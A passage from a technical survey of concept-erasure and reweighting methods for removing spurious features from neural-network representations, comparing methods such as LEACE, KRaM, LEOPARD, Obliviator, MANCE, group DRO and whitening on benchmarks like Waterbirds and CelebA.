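In one test, every 0 in the training images was red and every 1 was green. An ordinary classifier trained to name the digit was 56.0% accurate when colour no longer matched the digit, and EvA raised this to 97.3%. If He and colleagues refitted the head on unbiased images in this test, that could account for much of the gain. They report a 4.8% relative improvement over earlier methods on Waterbirds without unbiased training data, but they still used unbiased data to choose how many weights to erase. The confidence rule also assumes that the strongest evidence is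 spurious, which may not be true.

Neuron ablation depends on the network having separate neurons for the concept and the task. Le and colleagues found some neurons for spurious features, some for task features and some that mixed the two. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) scored neurons by how much they respond to the background. In a ResNet-50, a linear classifier using only the 50 neurons least tied to the background had much higher worst-group accuracy than one using all the neurons. The same selection did not help in DINOv2, probably because each neuron mixed background and object. Such a network needs a dictionary or a linear eraser, which can use directions that don't match single neurons.

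Removing too much of a spurious feature can also harm another group. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) weakens the connections through which a spurious feature acts. On MetaShift, the best setting brought worst-group accuracy to within 0.1 points of the average. Beyond that setting, worst-group accuracy fell again because predictions for a different group still relied on the removed feature, and that group became the worst.

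## Checking what remains after removal

An attempt to remove a concept can fail in different ways. The concept may still be readable, the classifier may still use it, or the eraser may have deleted the task features along with it. No single test detects all of these failures, so an evaluator should run five, using examples that played no part in fitting the eraser:

1. **Linear leakage.** Train a new linear probe on the edited representations and compare its accuracy with always guessing the most common concept value. An old probe is useless here, because the eraser may only have moved the concept to other directions.
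2. **Nonlinear leakage.** Repeat the test with several nonlinear probes, such as small neural networks, and record the highest accuracy.
3. **Leakage on group-balanced data.** Repeat both tests with equal weight on the four groups, so that the task label carries no information about the concept.
4. **Accuracy by group.** Compare all four groups with those of a head refitted in the same way on the untouched representation.
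5. **Changed inputs.** Change the concept in some inputs, keep everything else the same, and measure how far the predictions move.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Linear leakage | Linear probes learn little about the concept from this data | Whether nonlinear probes would succeed, or whether the task features survived |
| Nonlinear leakage | These particular probes fail | Whether a stronger probe would succeed |
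| Balanced leakage | These probes find little beyond what the task features imply | Whether the classifier uses any remaining trace |
| Accuracy by group | The classifier works for every group | Whether someone else could read the concept |
| Changed inputs | Predictions do not depend on the edited form of the concept | Whether they depend on forms that the edits missed |

Accuracy in small groups is noisy. With 100 test images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points.

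### What a probe's accuracy means

A probe that performs at chance does not prove that a concept has been removed, because a stronger probe may still detect it. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, trained a small neural network to predict gender from word vectors after erasure. It was 86.3% accurate after INLP and 95.5% after RLACE, two methods designed to hide concepts from linear classifiers.

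Different nonlinear probes can also give different results. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied the nonlinear eraser KRaM to BERT representations of Bias in Bios. Their probe predicted gender with 56.4% accuracy, 2.9 points above chance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used the best of several probes on the same kind of data and found that accuracy stayed at least 8 points above chance after erasure with KRaM or any of the other earlier methods. The two teams fitted KRaM separately, so the choice of probe may not explain the whole difference.

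The ranking of erasure methods can depend on how leakage is measured. Besides probe accuracy, Saillenfest and Lemberger estimated description length, which is higher when the concept is harder for a probe to learn. One version of their own eraser hid gender better than an earlier method, FaRM, when measured by probe accuracy (55.9% against 58.8%), but FaRM did better on description length (237 kilobits against 192).

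A probe that predicts the concept with above-chance accuracy does not prove that the classifier uses the concept. The probe may rely on task features that correlate with the concept, or the representation may contain the concept without the classifier's head using it.

Balanced data helps with the first of these problems. In the earlier example, a probe could still predict the concept on the training data after ideal removal, but it would do no better than chance on balanced data. The harmful eraser showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator who measured leakage only on the training data would therefore choose the harmful eraser.

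Holstege and colleagues found a similar problem in synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They tried to reconstruct the concept feature from the edited representations, using test data without the correlation. LEACE had prevented the concept label from being predicted, but the representations still contained information about the underlying feature.

### Adversarial removal and its blind spot

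Adversarial removal, which predates most of the erasers in this field, trains a network and a probe against each other. The probe learns to predict the concept from the representation, while the encoder and head minimise

$$L=L_{\text{task}}-L_{\text{probe}}$$

The encoder's training objective therefore improves whenever the probe does worse. Ideally, its final representation is useful for the task but contains no information about the concept.

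Kumar and colleagues, who proved why INLP damages task features, also analyzed this method. They consider a frozen representation with separate task and concept features, followed by a new linear layer meant to remove the concept. Under conditions similar to those of their INLP result, they prove that there is a layer that still uses the concept but gives the task classifier a larger margin than the correct layer does, with exactly the same probe accuracy.

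This can happen with four examples whose task and concept features are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of each feature gives its label, and the new layer outputs a single number. The correct layer outputs the task feature alone, so the task margin is 1. A second layer outputs 0.89 times the task feature plus 0.45 times the concept feature, which gives 1.34, −1.34, 2.24 and −2.24. Both layers put the four examples in the same order, so every threshold probe for the concept on one layer has a counterpart on the other with the same accuracy. With the second layer, the task classifier still labels all four examples correctly, and its margin rises to 1.34.

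Training for a large margin therefore selects the second layer, which uses the concept. On a new example at (0.4, −1), whose task label is positive, this layer outputs −0.09, so the classifier gets it wrong. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, under further assumptions about the examples nearest the boundary, minimizing the combined loss L selects the wrong layer too.

The experiments used RoBERTa, with the adversarial strength that removed the concept most effectively. On MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words but left a substantial amount. Probe accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on how often the task and concept labels agreed. It would stop there even after perfect removal, because the task features predict the concept that often, so the probe could not show that removal had failed. On two Twitter datasets, adversarial training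 did not significantly reduce reliance on the concept. On synthetic text, ordinary training produced a classifier that did not use the concept, while adversarial training produced one that did.

Accuracy by group can show that removal failed. When Holstege and colleagues used one linear adversary on Waterbirds, with 90% agreement between bird type and background, worst-group accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary training. Accuracy was 98% and 93% on the majority groups but 71% and 77% on the minority groups, so the classifier was evidently still using the background.

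### The spuriousness score

To measure this reliance without knowing which features encode the concept, Kumar and colleagues compare a classifier f with a *clean* classifier, one that does not use the concept. They train the clean classifier on examples that all have the same concept value. The *spuriousness score* is

$$\psi(f)=\left|\,1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(S_{min})}{\mathrm{Acc}_{clean}(S_{min})}\right|$$

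where S_min contains the minority examples, in which the usual correlation fails. If the clean classifier gets 90% of them right and f gets 60%, the score is 1 − 0.60/0.90 = 0.33. A score of zero means that f does as well on the minority as a classifier that never used the concept.

On synthetic text, where the concept was sentence length, Kumar and colleagues also changed the length directly and measured how much the predicted probability changed. The two measures had a correlation of 0.83.

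The score can miss the damage that linear erasers do because it excludes the majority groups. On Waterbirds at 90% agreement, LEACE had 91% and 95% accuracy in the minority groups but only 61% in the worst majority group. A network that Holstege and colleagues trained at 50% agreement can serve as the clean classifier, with 89% and 92% on the minority groups. If the two minority groups are weighted equally, LEACE scores 0.03 and ordinary training scores 0.17, so LEACE looks far better by this measure even though its worst-group accuracy is lower. Evaluators should therefore calculate the same ratio for the majority groups.

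### The clean-classifier check

Clean classifiers also provide a direct test of an eraser:

1. Train a classifier on examples that all have one concept value.
2. Fit the eraser on data in which the concept varies and is correlated with the task.
3. Apply the eraser to the clean classifier's representation and measure accuracy by group and the spuriousness score.

The clean classifier did not rely on the concept, so a sound removal method should leave its accuracy unchanged and should not make it depend on the concept. INLP failed this check on all four of Kumar and colleagues' datasets. Adversarial training also failed. The clean classifier's spuriousness score stayed low for the first six rounds of training and then rose, regardless of the correlation.

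When Holstege and colleagues ran this check on BERT, only JSE passed. The other erasers lowered worst-group accuracy, and the drop grew with the correlation in the data used to fit them.

Passing the check shows only that an eraser does not harm that classifier. An eraser that changes nothing would always pass, so a leakage test is also needed.

### Deep Concept Removal

In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) tried to fix adversarial training by training the adversary on a separate *concept dataset* and applying it to several layers at once. For CelebA, the concept dataset contained only people with brown hair, so the adversary could not use hair colour to predict gender. This restriction addresses one reason why probes pick up task features.

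The adversary is a linear classifier with weight vector v. The method adds the squared length of v to the network's loss instead of training the network to raise the adversary's loss. The reasoning is that v should shrink to zero when the representation contains no information about the concept. The network could also shrink v by scaling up its representation, so the method normalises the representation first.

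To decide which layers need an adversary, Klochkov and colleagues trained networks on digits with background stripes whose angle revealed the digit, then tested them on digits without stripes. With an adversary on the last hidden layer only, two networks reached up to 98% accuracy. A third, whose middle layers were much wider than its last one, reached 84%. Adding an adversary to its widest middle layer raised this to about 98%. They suspect that a network mixes the concept with other features when it compresses a wide layer into a narrow one. They therefore recommend placing adversaries on the layers just before such compression.

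The benchmark results were uneven:

| Method | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% |
| Deep Concept Removal | 83.9% | 68.2% |
| Worst-group optimisation, using group labels | 86.9% | 87.1% |

The figures for the other two methods come from another paper, which limits the comparison, but a 17-point loss on Waterbirds is too large to ignore. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that low-level features such as backgrounds are harder to remove than high-level ones. The method is now mainly of historical interest, and they acknowledge that it does not scale well to bigger models.

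### KRaM: keeping similar examples apart

Later work returned to frozen representations and tried to remove nonlinear traces of the concept. Early kernel methods mapped each representation into a larger space of nonlinear features and erased the concept linearly there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this hides the concept only from linear classifiers in that space, so a different nonlinear probe can still detect it.

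KRaM, from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, trains a neural network to rearrange the representations so that distance no longer reflects the concept. It uses the *rate-distortion function*, which estimates how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors to within an error ε and grows as the vectors spread out. For n vectors with d dimensions, stored as the rows of Z, the version that KRaM maximises is

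$$R(Z\mid K)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\,ZZ^{\top}\odot K\Big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For a categorical concept, K is 1 for pairs of examples that share a concept value and 0 for other pairs, so only examples with the same value affect each other. If d/(nε²) = 1, R for two vectors of length 1 with the same concept value is 0.79 bits when the vectors are identical and 1 bit when they are perpendicular. Maximising R therefore pushes examples with the same concept value apart. A penalty keeps the total spread of the data near its original level, because otherwise the groups could expand and remain separable.

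On word vectors, KRaM lowered the nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender from 100% to 52.6%, but the correlation between word similarities and human judgements also fell, from 0.70 to 0.48. On coloured digits, where background colour and digit had a correlation of 0.8 in training and none in testing, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 87.1%. This is one of the few results for a nonlinear eraser that bears directly on spurious correlation, although it is an average, not a worst-group figure. On CelebA, a probe could still detect make-up 69.6% of the time, down from 85.7%.

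### LEOPARD: matching whole distributions

LEACE makes the average representations of the concept groups equal. LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger, tries to make their whole distributions equal by learning an orthogonal projection that keeps r directions. It minimises the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the groups after projection:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,u)$$

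Here x and x′ come from one group, u and u′ come from the other, and the kernel k measures similarity. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

An earlier example shows how LEOPARD differs from LEACE. In one group, 90% of members have the value +1 and the rest have −9. In the other, 90% have −1 and the rest have +9. Both groups average zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the squared MMD between the groups is 1.42, so LEOPARD would still act on the difference.

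Matching distributions this way works poorly on strong linear signals, so a second version, Cascaded LEOPARD, first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE. The table shows the results for gender in Bias in Bios with frozen BERT representations.

| Method | Gender probe (chance 53.5%) | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
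| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 directions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 directions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Low leakage came with a large loss of occupation accuracy for every method. LEOPARD had the best balance between the two here, but KRaM did better on DIAL, a set of tweets in two dialects. KRaM had 73.9% sentiment accuracy with 53.7% leakage, while Cascaded LEOPARD had 70.2% accuracy with 57.2% leakage. A linear projection has to delete many directions to hide a concept that is encoded nonlinearly.

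### Obliviator and the cost of nonlinear guardedness

Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, erases the concept with a nonlinear network and tracks how much task accuracy falls at each step. It measures dependence with the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which is large when examples with similar representations tend to have similar concept values. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are statistically independent. For a two-valued concept whose values have shares p and 1 − p, and a label kernel that equals 1 when two labels match and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² times the squared MMD. In that case, Obliviator differs from LEOPARD mainly in the transformations it allows and in how it preserves task accuracy.

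Each round has two steps:

1. Train a network to lower the representation's HSIC with the concept while keeping its HSIC with the task label, the original representation and the previous round's representation high.
2. Among nonlinear functions of the result that are uncorrelated with the concept, select those that correlate most with what the method should preserve. These become the input to the next round.

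On fine-tuned BERT representations, the best earlier eraser left nonlinear leakage 12 to 14 points above chance on three datasets. Obliviator reduced leakage to near chance on all three, with higher task accuracy at every level of leakage. It lost less accuracy when it could use task labels. On Bias in Bios, with task labels and representations from the language model DeepSeek, full erasure lowered occupation accuracy only mildly.

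Akbari and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost by removing a concept depends on how the model has entangled it with the task, which need not reflect a real-world link between the two. This explains why some models lose less accuracy than others, but there is also a limit that applies to every model.

#### A limit on perfect erasure

If a representation is independent of the background, so is every prediction made from it, whichever classifier head is used. A Waterbirds classifier must then predict "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds, even though waterbirds make up 85.2% of the water images and 1.6% of the land images in the training set.

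Suppose every group has an accuracy of at least q. The classifier then answers "waterbird" on at least 0.852q of the water images and "landbird" on at least 0.984q of the land images, which leaves at most 1 − 0.984q for "waterbird" on land. The two rates can be equal only if

$$q\le\frac{1}{0.852+0.984}=0.545$$

If the representation is perfectly independent of the background on the training data, worst-group accuracy therefore can't exceed 54%, which is below the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ordinary training. If the eraser must instead make the representation independent of the background on group-balanced data, both shares are 50% and this limit disappears. Saillenfest and Lemberger credit Zhao and Gordon (2022) with showing a related trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

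The same limit helps explain another of Akbari and colleagues' results. They skewed a sentiment dataset so that up to 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad tweets were in the other, and found that erasure reduced accuracy more as the skew increased. They attribute the larger loss to biased estimates of HSIC. But with an 80% skew, perfect independence limits worst-group accuracy to 1/(0.8 + 0.8) = 62.5%, so some of the loss would remain even if the estimates were exact.

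It is less clear how much information an eraser must destroy beyond this limit. In 2023, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues described the minimum distortion needed for full erasure as an open question.

### MANCE: staying near natural representations

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the idea that real inputs produce representations near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Edits that leave this surface are more likely to damage other information, so MANCE moves each representation only along it:

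1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept, and retrain it every eight rounds.
2. For each representation, find the nearest unedited ones and the directions in which they vary most. These directions approximate the surface nearby.
3. Calculate the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. Keep only the part along the surface, with more weight on directions in which the neighbours vary more.
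4. Remove some of the representation's component along the result, moving it by at most a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

If the neighbours vary only along (1, 0) and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the edit changes only the first coordinate. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes up to two more directions in which the groups' variances differ.

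Avitan and colleagues tested text representations from 13 language models with three concepts each, for a total of 39 settings. They limited how far accuracy on another task could fall and chose the point with the least leakage within that limit. The table shows nonlinear leakage in points above chance and the number of settings in which each method could stay within the limit.

| Method | Loss of at most 1 point | Loss of at most 3 points |
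|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |
| MANCE++ without the surface constraint | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Avitan and colleagues used the test data to choose the best point for each iterative method, which favours methods that produce many candidates. They also give conflicting counts for Obliviator, with 39 settings inside the one-point limit in one table and 13 in another.

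The last row of the table suggests that the surface constraint matters, but that version also used one fixed step size instead of individual step limits. Some of the benefit may therefore come from smaller steps for representations with close neighbours.

MANCE took about eight minutes on the gender data, compared with seconds for LEACE. Like the other nonlinear erasers, it does not guarantee that a different probe would fail to recover the concept.

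### When nonlinear traces matter

Nonlinear traces of a concept matter if the classifier that uses the edited representations is nonlinear. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained neural networks to predict occupation from edited representations. Cascaded LEOPARD with 350 directions reduced the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men from 0.156 to 0.104, while accuracy fell from 79.5% to 72.7%.

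They also matter if the eraser acts in the middle of a network, since later layers can turn a nonlinear trace into a linear one. An eraser used there must return a vector of the original size. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator does not guarantee this, whereas MANCE edits the vectors in their original space.

Privacy is the most demanding case, because even if every probe a company has tried performs near chance, another probe might still recover the concept. If the concept must stay secret, releasing only the model's predictions reveals less than releasing its representations, although the predictions may still be correlated with the concept.

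For a linear head with two classes, nonlinear traces usually matter much less. The head can use only differences that appear in its single score, although skewed distributions can still reveal the concept there. Removing nonlinear traces can also lower task accuracy, as it did with KRaM and LEOPARD on Bias in Bios. Leakage also poorly predicts accuracy by group. In the tests in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, disentangling the concept from the task before applying an eraser raised worst-group accuracy by about 22 points on average at comparable leakage. If worst-group accuracy is the only aim, accuracy by group and tests on changed inputs are better grounds for accepting or rejecting an eraser than a nonlinear probe's score.

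## Comparing erasure with reweighting

Someone who only needs good worst-group accuracy can leave the representation unchanged and reweight the training examples. Reweighting weakens the correlation between concept and task in the head's training data. The concept is still available to the head, but relying on it no longer lowers the training loss. Erasure changes the representation instead of the data, which limits the information available to the head.

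A reweighted head can still combine the concept with other evidence, such as "not" with the verb that follows it. But reweighting does not change the representation, so anyone who later fits a new head to the original data will get a biased classifier again.

### How the reweighting methods work

*Group-weighted training* gives each of the four groups the same total weight. If group g has n_g examples and ℓ_i is the loss on example i, it minimises

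$$L=\frac14\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i$$

Sampling equally often from every group has the same effect on average as reweighting. In the Waterbirds training set, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. These uneven weights make the fitted head noisier. A standard estimate of the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 4,795 weighted images are equivalent to only about 650 equally weighted ones.

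*Subsampling* discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied when they introduced Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training:

$$\min_f\;\max_q\;\sum_g q_g\,L_g(f)$$

Here L_g is the average loss in group g, and the weights q_g add up to 1. At each step, the algorithm multiplies every group's weight by e^{ηL_g}, rescales the weights, and updates the classifier on the weighted loss. With η = 0.1, if one group's loss is 1 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other group's grows by 10.5% per step. Weight shifts toward the group with the highest loss, even if it is not the smallest group.

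*Just Train Twice* does without group labels in training by giving extra weight to the errors of a first model.

*Deep feature reweighting* (Kirichenko et al.) freezes the trained encoder and refits the head on held-out examples with concept labels, using the same number from each group. Held-out examples help because the network may already fit almost all of its training examples, which leaves little loss to reweight.

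Hill and colleagues describe two variants that refit the head without group labels. Class-balanced retraining gives every task class the same weight. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) also balances the classes, but within each class it gives more weight to examples where the original network assigned the correct label a low probability. An example's weight within its class is proportional to e^{−γp}, where p is that probability and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9.

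| Method | Where it needs concept labels |
|---|---|
| Group-weighted training, subsampling, group DRO | All training examples |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data, for choosing settings |
| Deep feature reweighting | The held-out examples used for refitting |
| AFR | Part of the validation data, for choosing settings |
| Class-balanced retraining | Nowhere |
| JSE | The examples used to estimate the subspaces and run its tests |

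Even a method that needs no concept labels requires some for measuring worst-group accuracy at the end.

### JSE against four reweighting methods

Holstege and colleagues compared JSE, their joint subspace eraser, with four reweighting methods. They fine-tuned a network on correlated data, applied each method only to the network's last layer, and tested the results on data without the correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy at 90% and 95% agreement between concept and task. It includes ordinary training and LEACE where results are available.

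| Method | Waterbirds, 90% | Waterbirds, 95% | CelebA, 90% | CelebA, 95% | MultiNLI, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.4% | – | 55.3% | – | 49.7% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | – | 59.6% | – | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 83.3% | 74.4% | 71.1% | 63.4% |
| Group-weighted training | 87.6% | 86.4% | 77.9% | 76.2% | 68.8% |
| Subsampling | 78.3% | 75.4% | 75.5% | 74.6% | 65.1% |
| Group DRO | 85.9% | 85.1% | 75.8% | 69.4% | 64.0% |
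| Just Train Twice | 74.9% | 62.7% | 63.4% | 50.2% | 55.2% |

Holstege and colleagues conclude that JSE matches or beats the reweighting methods except at very strong correlations, such as 95%, but their figures are somewhat less favourable to JSE. Group-weighted training was already ahead at 90% agreement, by 3.6 points on CelebA and 5.3 on MultiNLI (about two and three standard errors, respectively). On MultiNLI, it was ahead at every level of correlation, including none. The evidence that JSE matches reweighting therefore comes mostly from Waterbirds, where the two were within half a point of each other from 50% to 90% agreement.

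JSE probably falls behind at 95% because so few examples break the correlation. Holstege and colleagues also found that, in synthetic data, JSE separated the two features less well when the sample was small and the correlation was strong.

Subsampling did badly on Waterbirds because it discards so much data. The heads take 300 dimensions as input, and subsampling the original dataset, which has 95% agreement, leaves only 224 images. It leaves about 900 images in the CelebA experiment at 90% agreement, and about 10,000 sentence pairs in the MultiNLI experiment, where the head takes 100 dimensions. Subsampling came much closer to group weighting in both of these experiments.

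#### Was the comparison fair?

Restricting every method to the last layer may understate how well the competing methods perform, since they can also train the whole network. The restriction probably hurt Just Train Twice most. Li and colleagues list 86.7% for it on Waterbirds with whole-network training, 24 points above its last-layer result at 95% agreement. A last layer trained on a network that already fits its training data makes few errors, so the method has few examples to reweight. The validation data may also explain part of the gap. Holstege and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with the same correlation as the training data, whereas the standard Waterbirds validation set is much more balanced.

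Group DRO shows the opposite pattern. On Waterbirds, Park and colleagues list 78.6% for group DRO on the whole network, compared with 85.1% on the last layer alone.

The comparison also put the ordinary erasers at a disadvantage, because group-weighted training used balanced groups while LEACE was fitted on data with the original correlation, which makes it delete task features. Fitting LEACE on balanced groups would need no extra labels, and in the earlier worked example it gave the same accuracy as a balanced head. It might therefore have closed much of the 26-point gap between LEACE and group weighting on Waterbirds.

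### When concept labels are scarce

In a second test, Holstege and colleagues allowed only 500, 1,000 or 1,500 concept labels. The reweighting methods could train their heads only on the labelled images. JSE used the labels to estimate the concept subspace, removed it from every image, and then trained the head on the full dataset.

On Waterbirds, JSE had the best overall accuracy at each label budget, and its worst-group accuracy was slightly better than that of group weighting with 500 or 1,000 labels. On CelebA, group weighting and subsampling had better worst-group accuracy than JSE with 1,000 or 1,500 labels, but JSE outperformed both with 500. The CelebA results varied considerably between runs.

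The advantage with few labels makes sense because a random sample of 500 images from the original Waterbirds training set would contain about six waterbirds on land, and group weighting would give those six a quarter of the total weight.

However, a reweighting method can also use the unlabelled images. An engineer could train a probe on the 500 labelled ones, use it to guess the concept for the rest, and weight the examples by their guessed groups. Zhu and colleagues' inferred groups worked almost as well as true ones, so this method would be a stronger alternative to erasure than any in the test.

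Choosing which examples to label also helps. In Ahsan and colleagues' experiments, deep feature reweighting improved a ResNet-50 with just 25 labelled Waterbirds images from each group, though feature ablation did better.

### When balancing the groups overcorrects

JSE's advantage was clearest on synthetic data. When the task and concept features had a correlation of 0.8, JSE's worst-group accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 75.0% for group-weighted training and 75.9% for group DRO. Holstege and colleagues explain that reweighting protects against changes in how the concept's label relates to the task, while JSE protects against changes in how the concept's features relate to it.

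Suppose that waterbirds on water and landbirds on land each make up 40% of the training data, while waterbirds on land and landbirds on water each make up 10%. Some of the birds are too blurred to identify, and half of the blurred birds on land are waterbirds. Balancing the groups gives each waterbird on land four times the weight of each landbird on land. The head then learns that a blurred bird on land is a waterbird with 80% probability, although the true figure is 50%. It therefore treats a land background as evidence for a waterbird, the opposite of the correlation in the training data.

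The synthetic data have this structure because the task feature determines only the probability of the label. At a correlation of 0.7, group-weighted training was about 86% accurate on the minority groups but only 78% to 79% on the majority groups, as this explanation predicts. JSE was 83% to 84% accurate on all four groups.

The problem is smaller when the input makes the label clear, as most bird photographs do. It disappears if the task and concept features are independent within each group, as in the earlier worked example. Engineers can look for it by comparing the model's performance across groups after reweighting. If the model does clearly better on the minority groups than on the majority groups, the weights are probably too strong.

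### More than one spurious concept

Reweighting becomes harder with several concepts because each combination of concept and label values needs its own group. Two binary concepts and a binary task label make eight groups, and some may be nearly empty. Erasure can instead remove the concepts one at a time.

Holstege and colleagues tried this on CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour and the spurious concepts were gender and glasses. The table gives worst-group accuracy over the groups formed by combining hair colour with each concept.

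| Method | Gender groups | Glasses groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| JSE, gender removed | 80.0% | 71.8% |
| JSE, glasses removed | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| JSE, both removed | 78.7% | 69.0% |
| Group-weighted training on eight groups | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Group weighting did about as well as JSE on gender and nearly 10 points better on glasses, despite the small groups. JSE did worse on the glasses groups when it removed both gender and glasses than when it removed glasses alone. But the test set contained only 30 blond people with glasses, so the glasses figures are rough.

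### Why refitting the head works

Hill and colleagues concluded that refitting the head helps because of better group balance. They had first suspected that ordinary training collapses each class's representations towards an average dominated by the majority group, and that held-out examples escape this. But this collapse did not occur within the usual training time on any of their four datasets.

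They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, keeping the amount of data constant. For Waterbirds, they compared a network trained on all the data with one trained on 80% of it, with its head refitted on the remaining 20%. Refitting the head gave similar worst-group accuracy to training the whole network at the same ratio, and the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

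Variants without group labels can succeed because they bring the groups closer to balance. Balancing the two hair colours in CelebA raises the weight of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% of the total, because blond people are rare. AFR raises the weight of minority examples because the original network does badly on them. Neither balances the groups fully, and Hill and colleagues expect deep feature reweighting to remain the upper limit on how well head refitting can do without group labels.

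Another option is to select training examples by how informative they are, rather than subsampling at random. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) trains a deliberately biased network, then a second network that learns what the first one missed. The method uses the two networks' losses to score the difficulty of each example's spurious and task features separately, then chooses a subset based on these scores. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on a chosen 10% of the data improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%, without group labels.

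### Whitening the representation

Another way to make a head less biased is to rescale the representation before fitting it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the fact that training usually favours heads with small weights. A direction in which the representation varies a lot needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the score. If λ_k is the variance along direction k and v_k is the head's weight after scaling that direction to variance 1, the penalty on large weights is

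$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If the background direction has variance 25 and the bird direction has variance 1, the bird direction needs a squared weight 25 times as large to have the same effect on the score. Whitening makes the variances equal, which removes the background's advantage. LEACE also whitens the representation, but only as a step towards deleting a direction. Whitening alone deletes nothing and needs neither concept labels nor a suspected concept.

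With class-balanced heads on fine-tuned networks, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. It also helped significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and may be needed for the task.

Whitening also improved deep feature reweighting and AFR on Waterbirds, but it made no significant difference to either method on the other two datasets. Adding it to NeuronTune, a method that removes coordinates linked to errors, lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

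Their theorem also shows what whitening leaves behind. It covers synthetic data with many noise dimensions, in which the task and concept features have the same noise variance σ² before rescaling, and ρ is the correlation between the two labels. After whitening, the concept's influence on the score relative to the task feature's approaches

$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}$$

With ρ = 0.8, this is 2% when σ = 0.1 but 33% when σ = 0.5. The second case has the same ratio of weights as the head without erasure in the earlier worked example, where balancing the groups raised minority accuracy from 90% to 98%. Whitening therefore removes the advantage a concept gets from its large scale, but a head with a noisy task feature still gains from using the correlation. Reweighting addresses this remaining problem, so whitening and reweighting can work well together.

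Whitening magnifies directions with almost no variance, which may contain mostly noise. Holstege and colleagues limit this with an estimator that adjusts the variances before rescaling.

### Reweighting the whole network

When reweighting trains the whole network, the encoder can change as well as the head, but the network can also memorise the few minority examples more easily. In *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, Zhang (2025) tested group balancing on a ResNet-50 and BERT. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments, both when small groups were sampled more often and when their losses were given more weight. Larger loss weights caused a similar drop on MultiNLI. Reweighting may therefore work better in some cases when it is restricted to the last layer.

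SCER, from Park and colleagues, adds a direct penalty on the representation. It uses the two quantities in their formula for worst-group error, the head's response to the background (S) and to the class (C). The method trains the whole network to minimise

$$L=L_{\text{worst}}+\lambda_S\,S-\lambda_C\,C$$

where L_worst is the group DRO loss and the two λ values are settings. SCER thus combines reweighting with a soft form of erasure. It can shrink the background differences in the representation or turn the head away from them, and the last term discourages it from losing the bird. Like group DRO, it needs concept labels for all training examples.

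The table gives worst-group accuracies. PDE starts training on a small part of the data and gradually adds the rest. ElRep penalises large representations.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 30.9% |
| Group resampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 72.2% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
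| ElRep | 88.8% | 91.4% | 72.1% | 46.5% |
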